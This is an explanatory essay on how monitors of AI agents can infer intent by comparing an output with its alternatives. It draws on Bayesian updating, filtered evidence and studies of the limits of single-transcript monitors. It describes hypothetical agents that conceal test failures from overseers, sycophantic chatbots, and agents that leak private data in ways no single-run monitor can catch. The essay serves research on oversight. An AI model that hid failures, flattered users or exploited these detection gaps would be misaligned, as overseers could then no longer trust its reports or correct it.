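# Inferring an AI system's intent from what it could have output instead

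## What does it mean to judge an output by its alternatives?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first offered these models to the public as chatbots. They now also run them as agents, which edit files, execute commands and write a report when they finish. A person or program, usually called a *monitor*, has to check that work for unwanted behaviour by reading the system's outputs and sometimes the reasoning it writes before answering.

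Suppose an overseer asks a coding agent to repair a website's login page. The agent edits some files, runs the tests and reports, "The login tests pass." This is true, but the overseer later learns from the log that other tests failed in the same run.

*Literal reading* means judging an output only by whether its content is true, permitted and harmless. The login report is all three. *Contrastive reading* means asking why the system gave this output rather than one of the alternatives. An obvious alternative here is "The login tests pass, but four other tests fail." The agent may have left out the failures because it thought its job covered only the login page, or because it wanted the overseer to accept the work. The report fits both explanations equally well, so to choose between them, a monitor has to look at what else the agent might have written.

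Information theory has measured messages against their alternatives since its founding paper, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineer. He focused on the fact that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages", because the equipment has to work for every possible selection. If all the messages are equally likely, the information in choosing one is the logarithm of their number. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols delivers five bits per symbol, and a machine able to print only one symbol would deliver none, whatever the symbol stood for. Shannon was measuring how much a message narrows down the possibilities, not why the sender chose it. To infer the sender's motive, a monitor needs to know how probable the message was under each possible motive.

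### Bayes' rule for intent

The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. Applied to intent, meaning the effect for whose sake a system chose its output, it reads:

P(intent | output) ∝ P(output | intent) × P(intent)

P(intent) is the *prior*, the probability the monitor gave the intent before seeing the output. P(output | intent) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a system with that intent would produce this output in this situation. The monitor multiplies the two for each candidate intent, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Each rescaled product is a *posterior*, the probability of that intent given the output.

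Suppose 5% of agents are concealing, meaning they write their reports to keep bad news from the overseer, and the other 95% are candid. When other tests fail, the two kinds of agent behave as follows (the figures, like the case, are invented).

| Report when other tests fail | Candid agent | Concealing agent |
|---|---|---|
| "The login tests pass" and nothing more | 10% | 80% |
| A report that mentions the failures | 85% | 5% |
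| Anything else | 5% | 15% |

Out of 1,000 agents in this situation, 50 are concealing something, and 40 of those write the bare login report. Of the 950 candid agents, 95 also write it. So 40 of the 135 bare reports, or about 30%, come from concealing agents. Although the report is true, reading it raises the monitor's estimate of the probability of concealment roughly sixfold, from 5%, but the agent is still more likely to be candid.

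The reports that the agent did not write affect the result through the likelihoods, although the formula has no term for them. Under each intent, the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so a higher probability for one report leaves less for the others. Candid agents seldom write the bare report because they mostly write the fuller one.

If the overseer had asked only, "Do the login tests pass?", a candid agent might also give the bare report 80% of the time, since it answers the question. Of the 1,000 agents, 760 candid ones and 40 concealing ones would then write it, and 40 out of 800 is 5%, the same as the prior. The report has the same words and is just as true, but it is no longer evidence about intent. (It still carries information in Shannon's sense, since either kind of agent could have written something else.) In the original case, the monitor's estimate changed because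 concealing agents were eight times as likely as candid ones to write the report (80% versus 10%), whereas here both kinds are equally likely to write it.

The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which applies the same rule to the goals of animated characters, uses a flat prior to represent ignorance of what the characters want. A monitor that did the same with the login report, giving concealment and candour even odds, would put the probability of concealment at 89% instead of 30%. With a prior of one in a thousand, that probability would stay below 1%. Not knowing what an agent wants is a weak reason to use a flat prior when most agents are in fact candid.

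People seem to reason in roughly this way about each other's movements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants short animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The wall in its way was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants rated goals A and B about equally likely, since this was the shortest route to either. When it took the same route around a wall with a gap, they rated B less likely, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

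Their model makes the role of the untaken shortcut exact. It assumes that agents usually, though not always, take the cheapest way to their goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes out an assumption of the same form, which comes, leaving aside the agent's beliefs, to

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of action) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

where the cost is that of the best plan for reaching the goal after taking the action, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the cheaper option. The alternatives sit in the denominator. Let β be 1, and suppose that the way round costs an agent bound for B two steps more than the gap, while for an agent bound for A the two routes cost the same. With a solid wall there is one route, so its probability is 1 under either goal and the observer learns nothing. Open the gap, and the probability of going round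 falls to 50% for A and to about 12% for B. The same movements now favour A by about four to one.

Baker and colleagues found that the version of their model that lets goals change along the way correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule that uses only the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The two differed on a small group of trials with a gap, where the latest moves fitted A and B equally well and only the earlier choice of route distinguished them. In those trials, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had gone around, which the crude rule failed to predict. Contrastive reasoning improved the predictions only where the agent had passed up a real option. It was also easy to apply, because the maze fixed the available moves and the experimenters had told participants the possible goals. A written report has no such fixed options or list of goals, so the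 choice of *alternative set*, the outputs with which a monitor compares the actual one, is more open to dispute.

### Sampling the alternatives

With a person, the likelihoods are mostly guesswork. An overseer cannot return an employee to the same state of mind and ask again to see what else she might have written, because she remembers the first time.

One can come much closer with a language model. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model, formally, as just a conditional probability distribution over the next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens so far. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. This makes the model the kind of source Shannon described in 1948, which chooses each symbol with probabilities that depend on the preceding ones. The probability of a whole report is the product of the probabilities of its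 tokens. Anyone with access to the model and a saved copy of its input can run it a thousand times and count how often each output appears.

*Resampling* keeps the input the same. The monitor restores the instructions, the files and the log with the failed tests, then draws, say, a hundred new reports. If ninety of them mention the failures, the original omission was an unlucky draw. If only five do, omitting failures is part of the agent's *policy*, its full pattern of behaviour across situations. The monitor still cannot tell from the count why the agent omits them, because an agent that had innocently read its task too narrowly would do so just as regularly. The count also does not provide the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which are the frequencies of the bare report among candid agents and among concealing ones. It gives only the frequency for this agent, and the monitor does not know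 which kind this agent is.

In an *altered run*, the monitor changes one feature of the input and checks whether the output changes. For example, it might add a line telling the agent that the overseer has already read the full log, so the agent can no longer hide the failures. If the agent then reports them, its earlier omission depended on the overseer not knowing about them, as one would expect of concealment. If the agent still leaves them out, it looks more likely that the agent read the task narrowly.

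A monitor who resamples from the original request may get different counts than one who resamples from the end of the agent's reasoning, because the two are comparing the report with different alternatives. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five stretches of reasoning and drew several probability estimates from the end of each. About half the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing.

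The same study in effect includes a set of altered runs. Smolin and Wilder worded decisions with identical stakes as a probability threshold for acting, as costs for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models shifted their decisions with the wording, often requiring more certainty when the choice looked like a bet, while the strongest models hardly shifted. If a monitor adds a line about the log to a weak model's input, the report could therefore change merely because the surrounding text did.

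### Can a language model have an intent?

Many philosophers would object to the word "intent". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a speaker's intentions settle what a word means on a given occasion, such as whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. Language models, they say, have no such intentions, because their training teaches them only to predict tokens. They add that models choose tokens partly at random, so a model may give a true answer on one run and a false one on the next, whereas a person hesitating between two phrasings has one thought to express. They conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning.

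This argument doesn't help the literal reader either, because if "The login tests pass" has no meaning, it isn't true, and there is nothing to check. A more moderate position poses more of a problem for contrastive reading. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots may well lack communicative intentions and still produce meaningful language. On that view, a monitor may ask whether the report is true, but asking what the agent intended looks like a mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them.

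A weaker, behavioural notion of intent answers this objection. In this sense, a system's intent is the effect it chose its output to bring about, and an observer infers it from how the choice would change if that effect were unavailable or already secured. (Formal definitions of intention differ over how to state this test.) Such an intent implies nothing about consciousness and is far weaker than communicative intention in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, where a speaker aims to change a hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that aim. Concealment could hardly work like that, since an overseer who recognised the aim would read the log. The inference also works when the system's choices are random. Bayes' rule requires only a *selection rule* by which the sender decides what to output in each situation. This rule may be random, and 80% against 10% is a difference between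 two random rules.

Chalmers takes a similar approach in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribing "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the entity that persists through one conversation rather than to the model in the abstract. A toy experiment by Andreas suggests why the distinction matters. He trained a small network on 10,000 documents by three types of author with conflicting beliefs. The network as a whole had no coherent view of anything, but each document it generated was consistent with one author's beliefs. When he set its internal state to the average for one type of author, 89% of its documents followed that type. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. They would deny that a network's representations have the right content, but the experiment suggests that networks can have connections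 of that general kind.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in full-sized models. When experimenters inserted words into the model's answer that it had not chosen, the model by default described them as an accident. When they also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity, the model claimed to have meant the words. This suggests an internal difference between intended and unintended output. It is also a reason not to rely on simply asking an agent what it intended, since the experimenters could manufacture the answer.

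Experiments can test whether such talk predicts anything. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, then tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. It ranked 80% to 95% of those answers correctly for the most capable models and did much worse for weaker ones. This is evidence about belief in one-off decisions with a yes-or-no unknown, and it does not show that attributing intent would predict outputs as well. If a model's reports change a lot with the phrasing of the request, there may be no single intended effect that explains them, in which case the question of what the model intended has no good answer.

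## When is the literal content of a report enough?

A monitor who distrusts guesses about intent can take a report literally and add only its content to what is already known. This can lose information, because the speaker's choice to make a statement can be evidence too. A monitor who learns only that a statement is true can rule out the situations in which it is false. Situations in which the speaker would probably have said something else also become less likely once the monitor considers that the speaker chose to make this statement.

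### The Monty Hall problem

The best-known illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A car stands behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats stand behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open a different door with a goat behind it. He opens door 3 and lets the contestant switch to door 2.

A contestant who updates only on "the car is not behind door 3" is left with two equally likely doors. The probability that the car is behind door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the contestant has no reason to switch.

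Updating on the host's choice gives a different answer. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and suppose he tosses a fair coin. Then

P(car behind 1 | host opens 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

In 600 shows, the car would be behind each door about 200 times. The host would open door 3 in about 100 of the shows with the car behind door 1 and in all 200 with the car behind door 2, so switching wins two times in three.

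The literal answer would be correct with a different host. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on reasoning from selectively reported facts, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a host who always opens the same door, whatever is behind it. If that door reveals a goat, the other two are equally likely to hide the prize. He also imagines a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize. With that host the contestant should certainly stay, even though they see the same goat behind the same door as with the other hosts.

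### Coarsening at random

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, worked out when the simple method gives the right answer. They compare updating on the content of a report with updating on the fact that the sender gave it, assuming that all reports are true. The two agree for a given report exactly when

P(report | situation) is the same in every situation in which the report is true.

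The statisticians Heitjan and Rubin identified this condition in 1991, in work on incomplete data. It is called *coarsening at random* because a report that only narrows the truth down to a set of possibilities is a coarse version of it. If the condition holds, the likelihood in Bayes' rule is the same for every situation the report leaves open, so it cancels when the reader rescales the probabilities. In Monty Hall, the likelihood is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 2, so it doesn't cancel.

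The condition is sure to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap, meaning that no situation makes two of them true. A truthful sender then has only one report to send. When reports overlap, the condition is hard to satisfy. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with two possible reports it cannot hold for both unless it is either certain or impossible that both are true.

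The Monty Hall problem shows why, because under the usual rules no habit of the host's makes the literal reading right for both doors he might open. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. The host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so the literal reading of "opens door 3" is right only if he also opens it every time the car is behind door 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, and a contestant who sees door 2 open and answers "one half" is badly wrong.

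Three overlapping reports leave slightly more room for the literal content to be enough. Suppose the host ignores the contestant's pick and tosses a fair coin to choose which of the two goat doors to open. He now opens door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so a contestant who sees a goat there is right to give each remaining door a probability of one half. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, use an example with this structure and point out that it needs a fair coin, because the condition can fail with a biased one. They expect the condition to hold very rarely in practice except where the choice of what to observe is independent of the facts.

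### A report on two backups

Suppose an agent tests two backups, A and B, each of which independently restores correctly 80% of the time. The agent truthfully writes "Backup A works", and the overseer wants to know whether B works too. The report doesn't mention B, so a literal reader keeps the probability that B works at 80%. The table gives the correct probability under four invented rules for choosing what to report.

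| Selection rule | Chance of writing "A works" if both work | Chance if only A works | Probability that B works, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report on A | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Name one working backup, at random if both work | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Name B if it works, and A only if B has failed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Report any failure, and write "A works" only if there is none | 100% | 0% | 100% |

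Before the report, the odds that B works are 4 to 1. The reader multiplies these odds by the ratio of the second column to the third, so under the second rule they become 2 to 1, a 67% probability that B works. Only the first rule satisfies coarsening at random. A literal reader is too optimistic about B under the second and third rules and too pessimistic under the last.

However, A works under all four rules. If the report is true, an overseer who needs to know only about A can ignore the selection rule, because selection can mislead a reader only about things the report's content leaves open.

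Intent is usually one of those things. The condition can be applied to intent if a "situation" includes the agent's intent as well as the state of the backups. It then requires that agents with different intents be equally likely to write the report, given the same facts. The login-tests example met this requirement when the overseer had asked only about the login tests, so reading the report literally lost nothing.

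An overseer cannot tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem that any frequencies of reports, from a finite set, are compatible with it. Suppose an overseer who does not know how often the backups fail counts 48% "A works", 48% "B works" and 4% "neither works". The second rule in the table produces these figures. The figures would be the same if the backups always worked or failed together, worked 96% of the time, and the agent named one at random whenever they worked. When the agent names A, B works two times in three in the first case and every time in the second. The overseer can tell the two cases apart by restoring a few backups, but not by collecting more reports.

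### The case for literal reading

Literal reading is useful even though the condition seldom holds, because literal claims are easier to check than inferences about intent. Anyone can check "Backup A works" by restoring backup A, and two people who do so should get the same result. "The agent mentioned A because B had failed" is much harder to check. Trying to restore B would show whether it had failed, but not whether that was why the agent left it out.

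A literal reader can also establish what a report states without a theory of the sender. A contrastive reader has to fill in the middle columns of the table, which Grünwald and Halpern concede is often impractical. They discuss Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier who radios her headquarters. Headquarters replies that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a certain part of it, and then the radio gives out. To update properly, she would need to know everything headquarters might have said and when it would have said it. She could hardly have listed those possibilities before hearing the answer. An agent's free-text report is more like this case than like a game show where the host has only two doors to open.

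A wrong assumption about the sender can also do more harm than no assumption. If the agent always reports on A, but the overseer assumes that it names A only when B has failed, the overseer will conclude that the backup, B, has failed, even though it works four times in five.

A monitor can point to a false statement when it objects to one, but when it accuses a system of misleading by omission, it relies on an estimate of what an honest system would have written. The accusation may be unfair, since most of the agents that left out the failures in the login-tests example were candid. Yudkowsky warns of a similar abuse among people, who can dismiss any evidence they dislike by saying, "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to think that an opponent's selection has hidden better ones, so they should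 still count the inconvenient facts the opponent presents.

These are good reasons to check the content first and to be slow to punish an omission, but not to conclude that backup B is probably fine. A reader who keeps the estimate that B works at 80% is also assuming that the agent was as likely to write the report with B broken as with B working.

### When a log can be taken at face value

Some records do satisfy coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that always does, in which an experimenter picks a sensor without regard to the facts, possibly at random, and the sensor returns the one reading that fits the facts. They were not writing about AI systems, but software that logs the result of every test, or of every tenth test, works the same way. A monitor can take its entries literally and treat the unlogged tests as unobserved.

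A log's entries are enough on their own only if the rule for which results to record doesn't depend on what the results are. Software that records only failures follows a fixed rule, but the absence of an entry for test 4 in its log means that test 4 passed. A monitor who read only the entries would miss this.

There is a second gap if the agent decides which tests to run. The software may log every run accurately, but if the agent avoids tests it expects to fail, the log will contain mostly passes. The monitor can still rely on the log for the tests the agent ran, but what those results suggest about the rest of the code depends on how the agent chose the tests.

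### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky's essay is about senders who deliberately choose which facts to report. In it, a clever arguer tries to sell a box that might contain a diamond. He must tell the truth, but he can leave out whatever he likes. He points to a blue stamp on the box, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer took each such fact at face value, a seller with enough facts to choose from could convince him of anything.

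Yudkowsky works out a simpler case in which a coin is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or towards tails. Each head doubles the odds of a heads bias and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads.

If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 for a heads bias. If he was reporting all the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against. If he had decided to mention those flips only when the full record made a heads bias more than 98% probable, the record must contain at least eight heads, and the odds are at least 64 to 1 in favour. Yudkowsky argues that the listener has to update on the fact that a speaker with a particular rule for what to report said these words.

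If the rule is to report all the heads, five heads leave the odds even. A speaker who truthfully lists only four makes a heads bias less likely, at 1 to 4, even though each head on the list supports it, because the end of the list is also evidence. Yudkowsky describes the same effect with the diamond seller in a comment below the essay. The buyer's confidence should rise with each point the seller makes, because he had at least that many, and then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because he has no more. If a power cut had silenced the coin-flipper after his fourth head, the listener would know only that there were at least four, and the odds would be a little over 2 to 1 in favour of a heads bias.

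Once an agent's report is finished, a monitor can also draw conclusions from what the report leaves out. If the report was meant to list every success and lists only four for a task with ten parts, the other six parts may have failed.

### When the selection rule is unknown

In the coin example the listener knows the speaker's rule, but overseers often don't know an agent's. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, propose considering every possible rule and accepting a range of probabilities. In their example, 1% of people have a disease, the test for it is never wrong, and one patient's result is missing. The patient is 99% likely to be healthy only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative ones do, the patient is certainly healthy. Without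 any information about how results go missing, the probability of health could be anything from 0 to 1. The four backup rules leave an overseer equally uncertain about B.

That is nearly useless for the patient, and De Cooman and Zaffalon's remedy is to find out how results go missing. But sometimes a range is enough to act on. In the Monty Hall problem, let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, the contestant's pick. Once he has opened door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. Switching is therefore at least as likely to win as staying, whatever the value of q.

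*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) offers a method for a reader who wants a single probability for each outcome. It assumes that the sender picks reports to make the reader's predictions as bad as possible, and the reader chooses the prediction with the smallest expected loss in that worst case. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and can report either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". On hearing the first report, a literal reader gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. With the usual logarithmic penalty for bad predictions, the robust answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 could have led to the other report.

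The method gives the familiar 1/3 for the contestant's door in Monty Hall. For the backups, it gives 2/3 for B, provided the overseer knows that the agent names exactly one working backup whenever there is one. The calculation needs a list of the possible reports, which the overseer can't write without that knowledge. Van Ommen and colleagues also admit that senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. A company may want to look good instead. The probability from their method is best understood as a safeguard for a reader who doesn't know the sender's aim.

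An overseer often knows part of the rule that determines what a report leaves out. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) divides the process that makes observations incomplete into a part known not to be selective and a part about which nothing is known. This avoids both the overconfidence of ordinary updating and the pessimism of assuming that anything is possible. This approach suits an overseer who trusts the logging software but doesn't know how the agent decides what goes into its summary.

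Grünwald and Halpern mention a cruder option, ignoring the new information altogether, and claim that in many situations this does better than updating on the literal content. It does in Monty Hall, at least for door 1, whose probability correctly stays at 1/3 if the host tosses a fair coin.

An overseer can also bring in a second source. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given fact. He thinks it works less well for questions with more than two sides. For an agent's report, the overseer usually has a simpler option because, unlike the contestant, they can often set the rule. If the instructions require a line on each backup, whatever its state, even a strictly literal monitor can tell that a report mentioning only A is incomplete.

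## How much can a monitor learn from a single transcript?

If a rule requires a line for every backup, a monitor can notice when one is missing, but some unwanted behaviour leaves no such gap. Suppose a user writes, "I think books are better than movies. Do you agree?" and a chatbot says yes. A monitor with the *transcript*, the full record of that run, can't tell whether the chatbot favours books or would have agreed with whatever the user believed, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*.

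*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) separated sycophancy from stable preference by giving a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user put movies first, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, it mostly agreed with whichever preference the user stated. A single conversation in which the model agreed with the user would have looked the same on either topic.

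In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue that sycophancy is counterfactual by definition. To call an answer sycophantic is to claim that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had expressed another view. Computer scientists call the requirement that answers not change in this way a *hyperproperty*, because it concerns how several runs relate to each other. Two runs are enough to show a violation, at least in a system without randomness. Other hyperproperties are harder to monitor. As *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains, some require that a certain run exist, and a monitor that hasn't seen it yet can't know whether it will turn up later.

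*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings. The user lets it share when she is free but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the agent offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the agent offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so each offer is allowed, but comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on why she is busy, which the agent was supposed to keep private.

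They prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violations of this kind. The rule is that two runs with the same shareable information must lead to the same offer. Breaking it takes two runs with different offers, so a single run on its own always complies, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run can't flag anything.

A monitor that tolerates some false alarms might still be better than no monitor. If agents that leak the interview usually offer slot 11, offering slot 11 is some evidence of a leak.

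### The total-variation bound

How much a monitor can learn from a single transcript depends on how different the transcripts of compliant and violating runs are. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) quantifies this. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from compliant runs and P₁ the distribution from violating ones. The monitor reads one transcript and either approves or blocks it. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of compliant runs it approves and the share of violating runs it blocks. Tossing a coin scores 50%, and so does approving everything.

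Call the set of transcripts that the monitor approves A. It approves a share P₀(A) of compliant runs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of violating ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The monitor affects this only through its choice of A. The *total variation distance* between P₀ and P₁, or TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set A. Therefore

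balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The best monitor reaches this limit by approving the transcripts that are more likely in compliant runs than in violating ones. Randomizing its decisions wouldn't help, because a randomized monitor's score is an average of the scores of deterministic monitors.

If TV is 0, compliant and violating runs produce the same transcripts equally often, so every monitor scores 50%. TV is 0.5 if, for example, half of the violating runs contain something that never appears in a compliant run and the other half look just like compliant runs. A monitor that blocks only the runs it can distinguish approves all the compliant runs and catches half the violations, for a score of 75%. If TV is 1, the two kinds of run have no transcripts in common, so a monitor can score 100%.

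The same calculation applies to intent if P₀ and P₁ describe the reports of candid and concealing agents. A TV distance of 0 would mean that coarsening at random holds for intent. In the original login-tests example, the TV distance is 0.8. The best monitor blocks every report that doesn't mention the failures, which catches 95% of the concealing agents and approves 85% of the candid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. But balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the prior, and if 5% of agents are concealing, three quarters of the reports this monitor blocks come from candid agents.

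The inequality is a standard result, as Xu acknowledges. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used total variation distance to bound how well detectors of machine-written text can perform, and found that the distance from human writing shrank as language models improved. But *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) showed that with more samples from the same source, the distance between the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast. A monitor could likewise learn a lot from ten independent reports by the same agent, unless the distance for one report is zero, in which case no number of reports would help.

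### Leaks with a known distance

Nobody knows P₀ and P₁ for an agent's transcripts, so Xu built cases in which the distance between them follows from the construction. The cases involve a service that handles many customers at once, where a fault can give one customer another's data. A user asks for a piece of personal information, and the assistant states a value. The monitor must decide whether the session is safe to release.

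Xu used 40 kinds of information, or domains, each with four plausible values. For a TV of 0, Xu drew two of the four values and tossed a fair coin to decide which belonged to the user and which to another customer. A clean run showed the user's value, and a leak showed the other customer's. The coin toss made each value equally likely to appear in a clean run or a leak. To raise the TV, Xu replaced some leaked values with ones from a different domain, as in "your delivery address is O+". No two domains shared any values, so replacing 30% of the leaked values gave a TV of exactly 0.3.

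Nine language models served as monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of 0, where no monitor can beat chance, they scored about 50%. At a TV of 1, where every leak was an obvious mismatch, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for its domain scored 100%.

The monitors could recognise a blood type, but most had to be told to look for one. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average score of the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. At a TV of 0, the instruction made no real difference (50.3% without it and 49.2% with it), which suggests that the cases contained no accidental clue.

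The original 60.9% probably understates what a careful monitor could do. The basic prompt asked only whether the session was safe, and Xu capped verdict-only answers at 40 tokens, leaving almost no room to reason first. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the limit, but with nine models only a strong relationship would have shown up.

A more basic difficulty is that a monitor may not know what to look for. In a control experiment, Xu made the leaks show a particular value from the correct domain, so that an address still looked like an address. The TV was again 1, and a monitor that knew which value to watch for could have scored 100%. The language models scored 49.8%, because nothing about addresses indicated which value mattered. The bound applies to a monitor that knows both distributions. An overseer who has never seen how concealing agents write may do no better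 than the language models did, even if those agents' reports differ greatly from candid ones.

### Imagined and executed comparisons

When a single transcript contains no evidence, the monitor could consider what the system would have said in other circumstances. Xu tested this on the cases with a TV of 0. Monitors received either one transcript, a transcript with a second run, or a transcript with the user's true stored value. In the second run, the same user made the same request, but the other customer's data had changed. If the assistant's answer changed too, the assistant had leaked data. Some monitors also received an explicit rule to compare the two values, block if they differed and approve if they matched.

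| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing with an imagined second run |
| A transcript and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| A transcript and the stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run could not have helped here. A monitor makes up that run from the transcript it already has, so its verdict still depends on that transcript alone, and even a more intelligent monitor would not score above 50%. The rest of the table shows that monitors that had the evidence often failed to use it until someone told them what to compare. One scored 49% even though it had the right answer.

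Xu also recorded the counterfactual values that the monitors generated. These matched the real value 1.2% of the time, while random guessing among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. (The 1.2% figure presumably covers only leaks, since in a clean run the second value is the same as the first.) In 62% of cases, the monitors repeated the value they had been shown, and then almost always approved the session. When they generated a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so only 15% of the time. It was reasonable not to block because of an invented discrepancy, but the right answer was then that they couldn't tell. When given that option, they chose it in 12.6% of cases, though it was correct in all of them. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions.

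A longer transcript didn't help either. Xu rebuilt the cases as agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and monitors given one run stayed at chance at every length. When monitors also had a second run and the rule, five of the seven held steady or improved as the sessions grew, but the other two lost up to 39 points.

Newer models also miss this kind of violation when they see only one run. Pandey and colleagues gave nine judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten versions of the scheduling case three times each. When judging a single run step by step, eight of the nine blocked nothing in the 30 trials, and the ninth blocked three, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. All nine always blocked an openly forbidden step, forwarding information to an outsider. When the judges saw both runs, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and the ninth in 17. These counts cover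 only pairs with a violation, so they don't show how often the same judges would flag a harmless pair.

Imagining the alternative can work when the model doing it is also the one giving the answer. Bhalla and Gligorić asked six models contentious yes-or-no questions and added a remark that leaned towards yes or no. They then had the models work out, before answering, what they would say if the remark had leaned the other way. This brought the remark's influence close to zero in most models. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most. It had said yes about 25 times as often when the remark favoured yes as when it favoured no, and afterwards it said yes about equally often in both cases. These models only had to reconsider the question themselves, whereas Xu's monitors had to guess another system's hidden data.

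A system's alternatives are not always as unpredictable as a randomly drawn address. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped another model predict how the first would answer a modified question. A monitor with such an explanation may be able to predict the second run quite well. But one could simply run the modified question instead, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes about training models to make such predictions.

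### A second run for sycophancy

Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, using 40 claims and seven monitors. An honest system gave the true verdict on each claim, and a sycophantic one gave whatever verdict the user favoured. Xu kept only transcripts in which the verdict agreed with the user. For the honest and sycophantic transcripts to be identical, the user must also have been right in both, since an honest system would have contradicted a mistaken one. (When the user is wrong, agreement is at least a false statement, and a literal reader who knows the facts can catch it.)

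The monitors averaged 49.6% with one transcript and 50.2% with an imagined second run. Accuracy rose to 80.6% with a real second run in which the user took the opposite side, and to 83.9% when the comparison rule was added. But individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). GPT-4o-mini was at chance on sycophancy despite scoring in the high nineties on leaks, so testing it only on leaks would not have revealed the problem. The mathematical limit applies to both properties, but a monitor's skill at comparing two runs has to be measured separately for each.

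### Running a system again when its outputs vary

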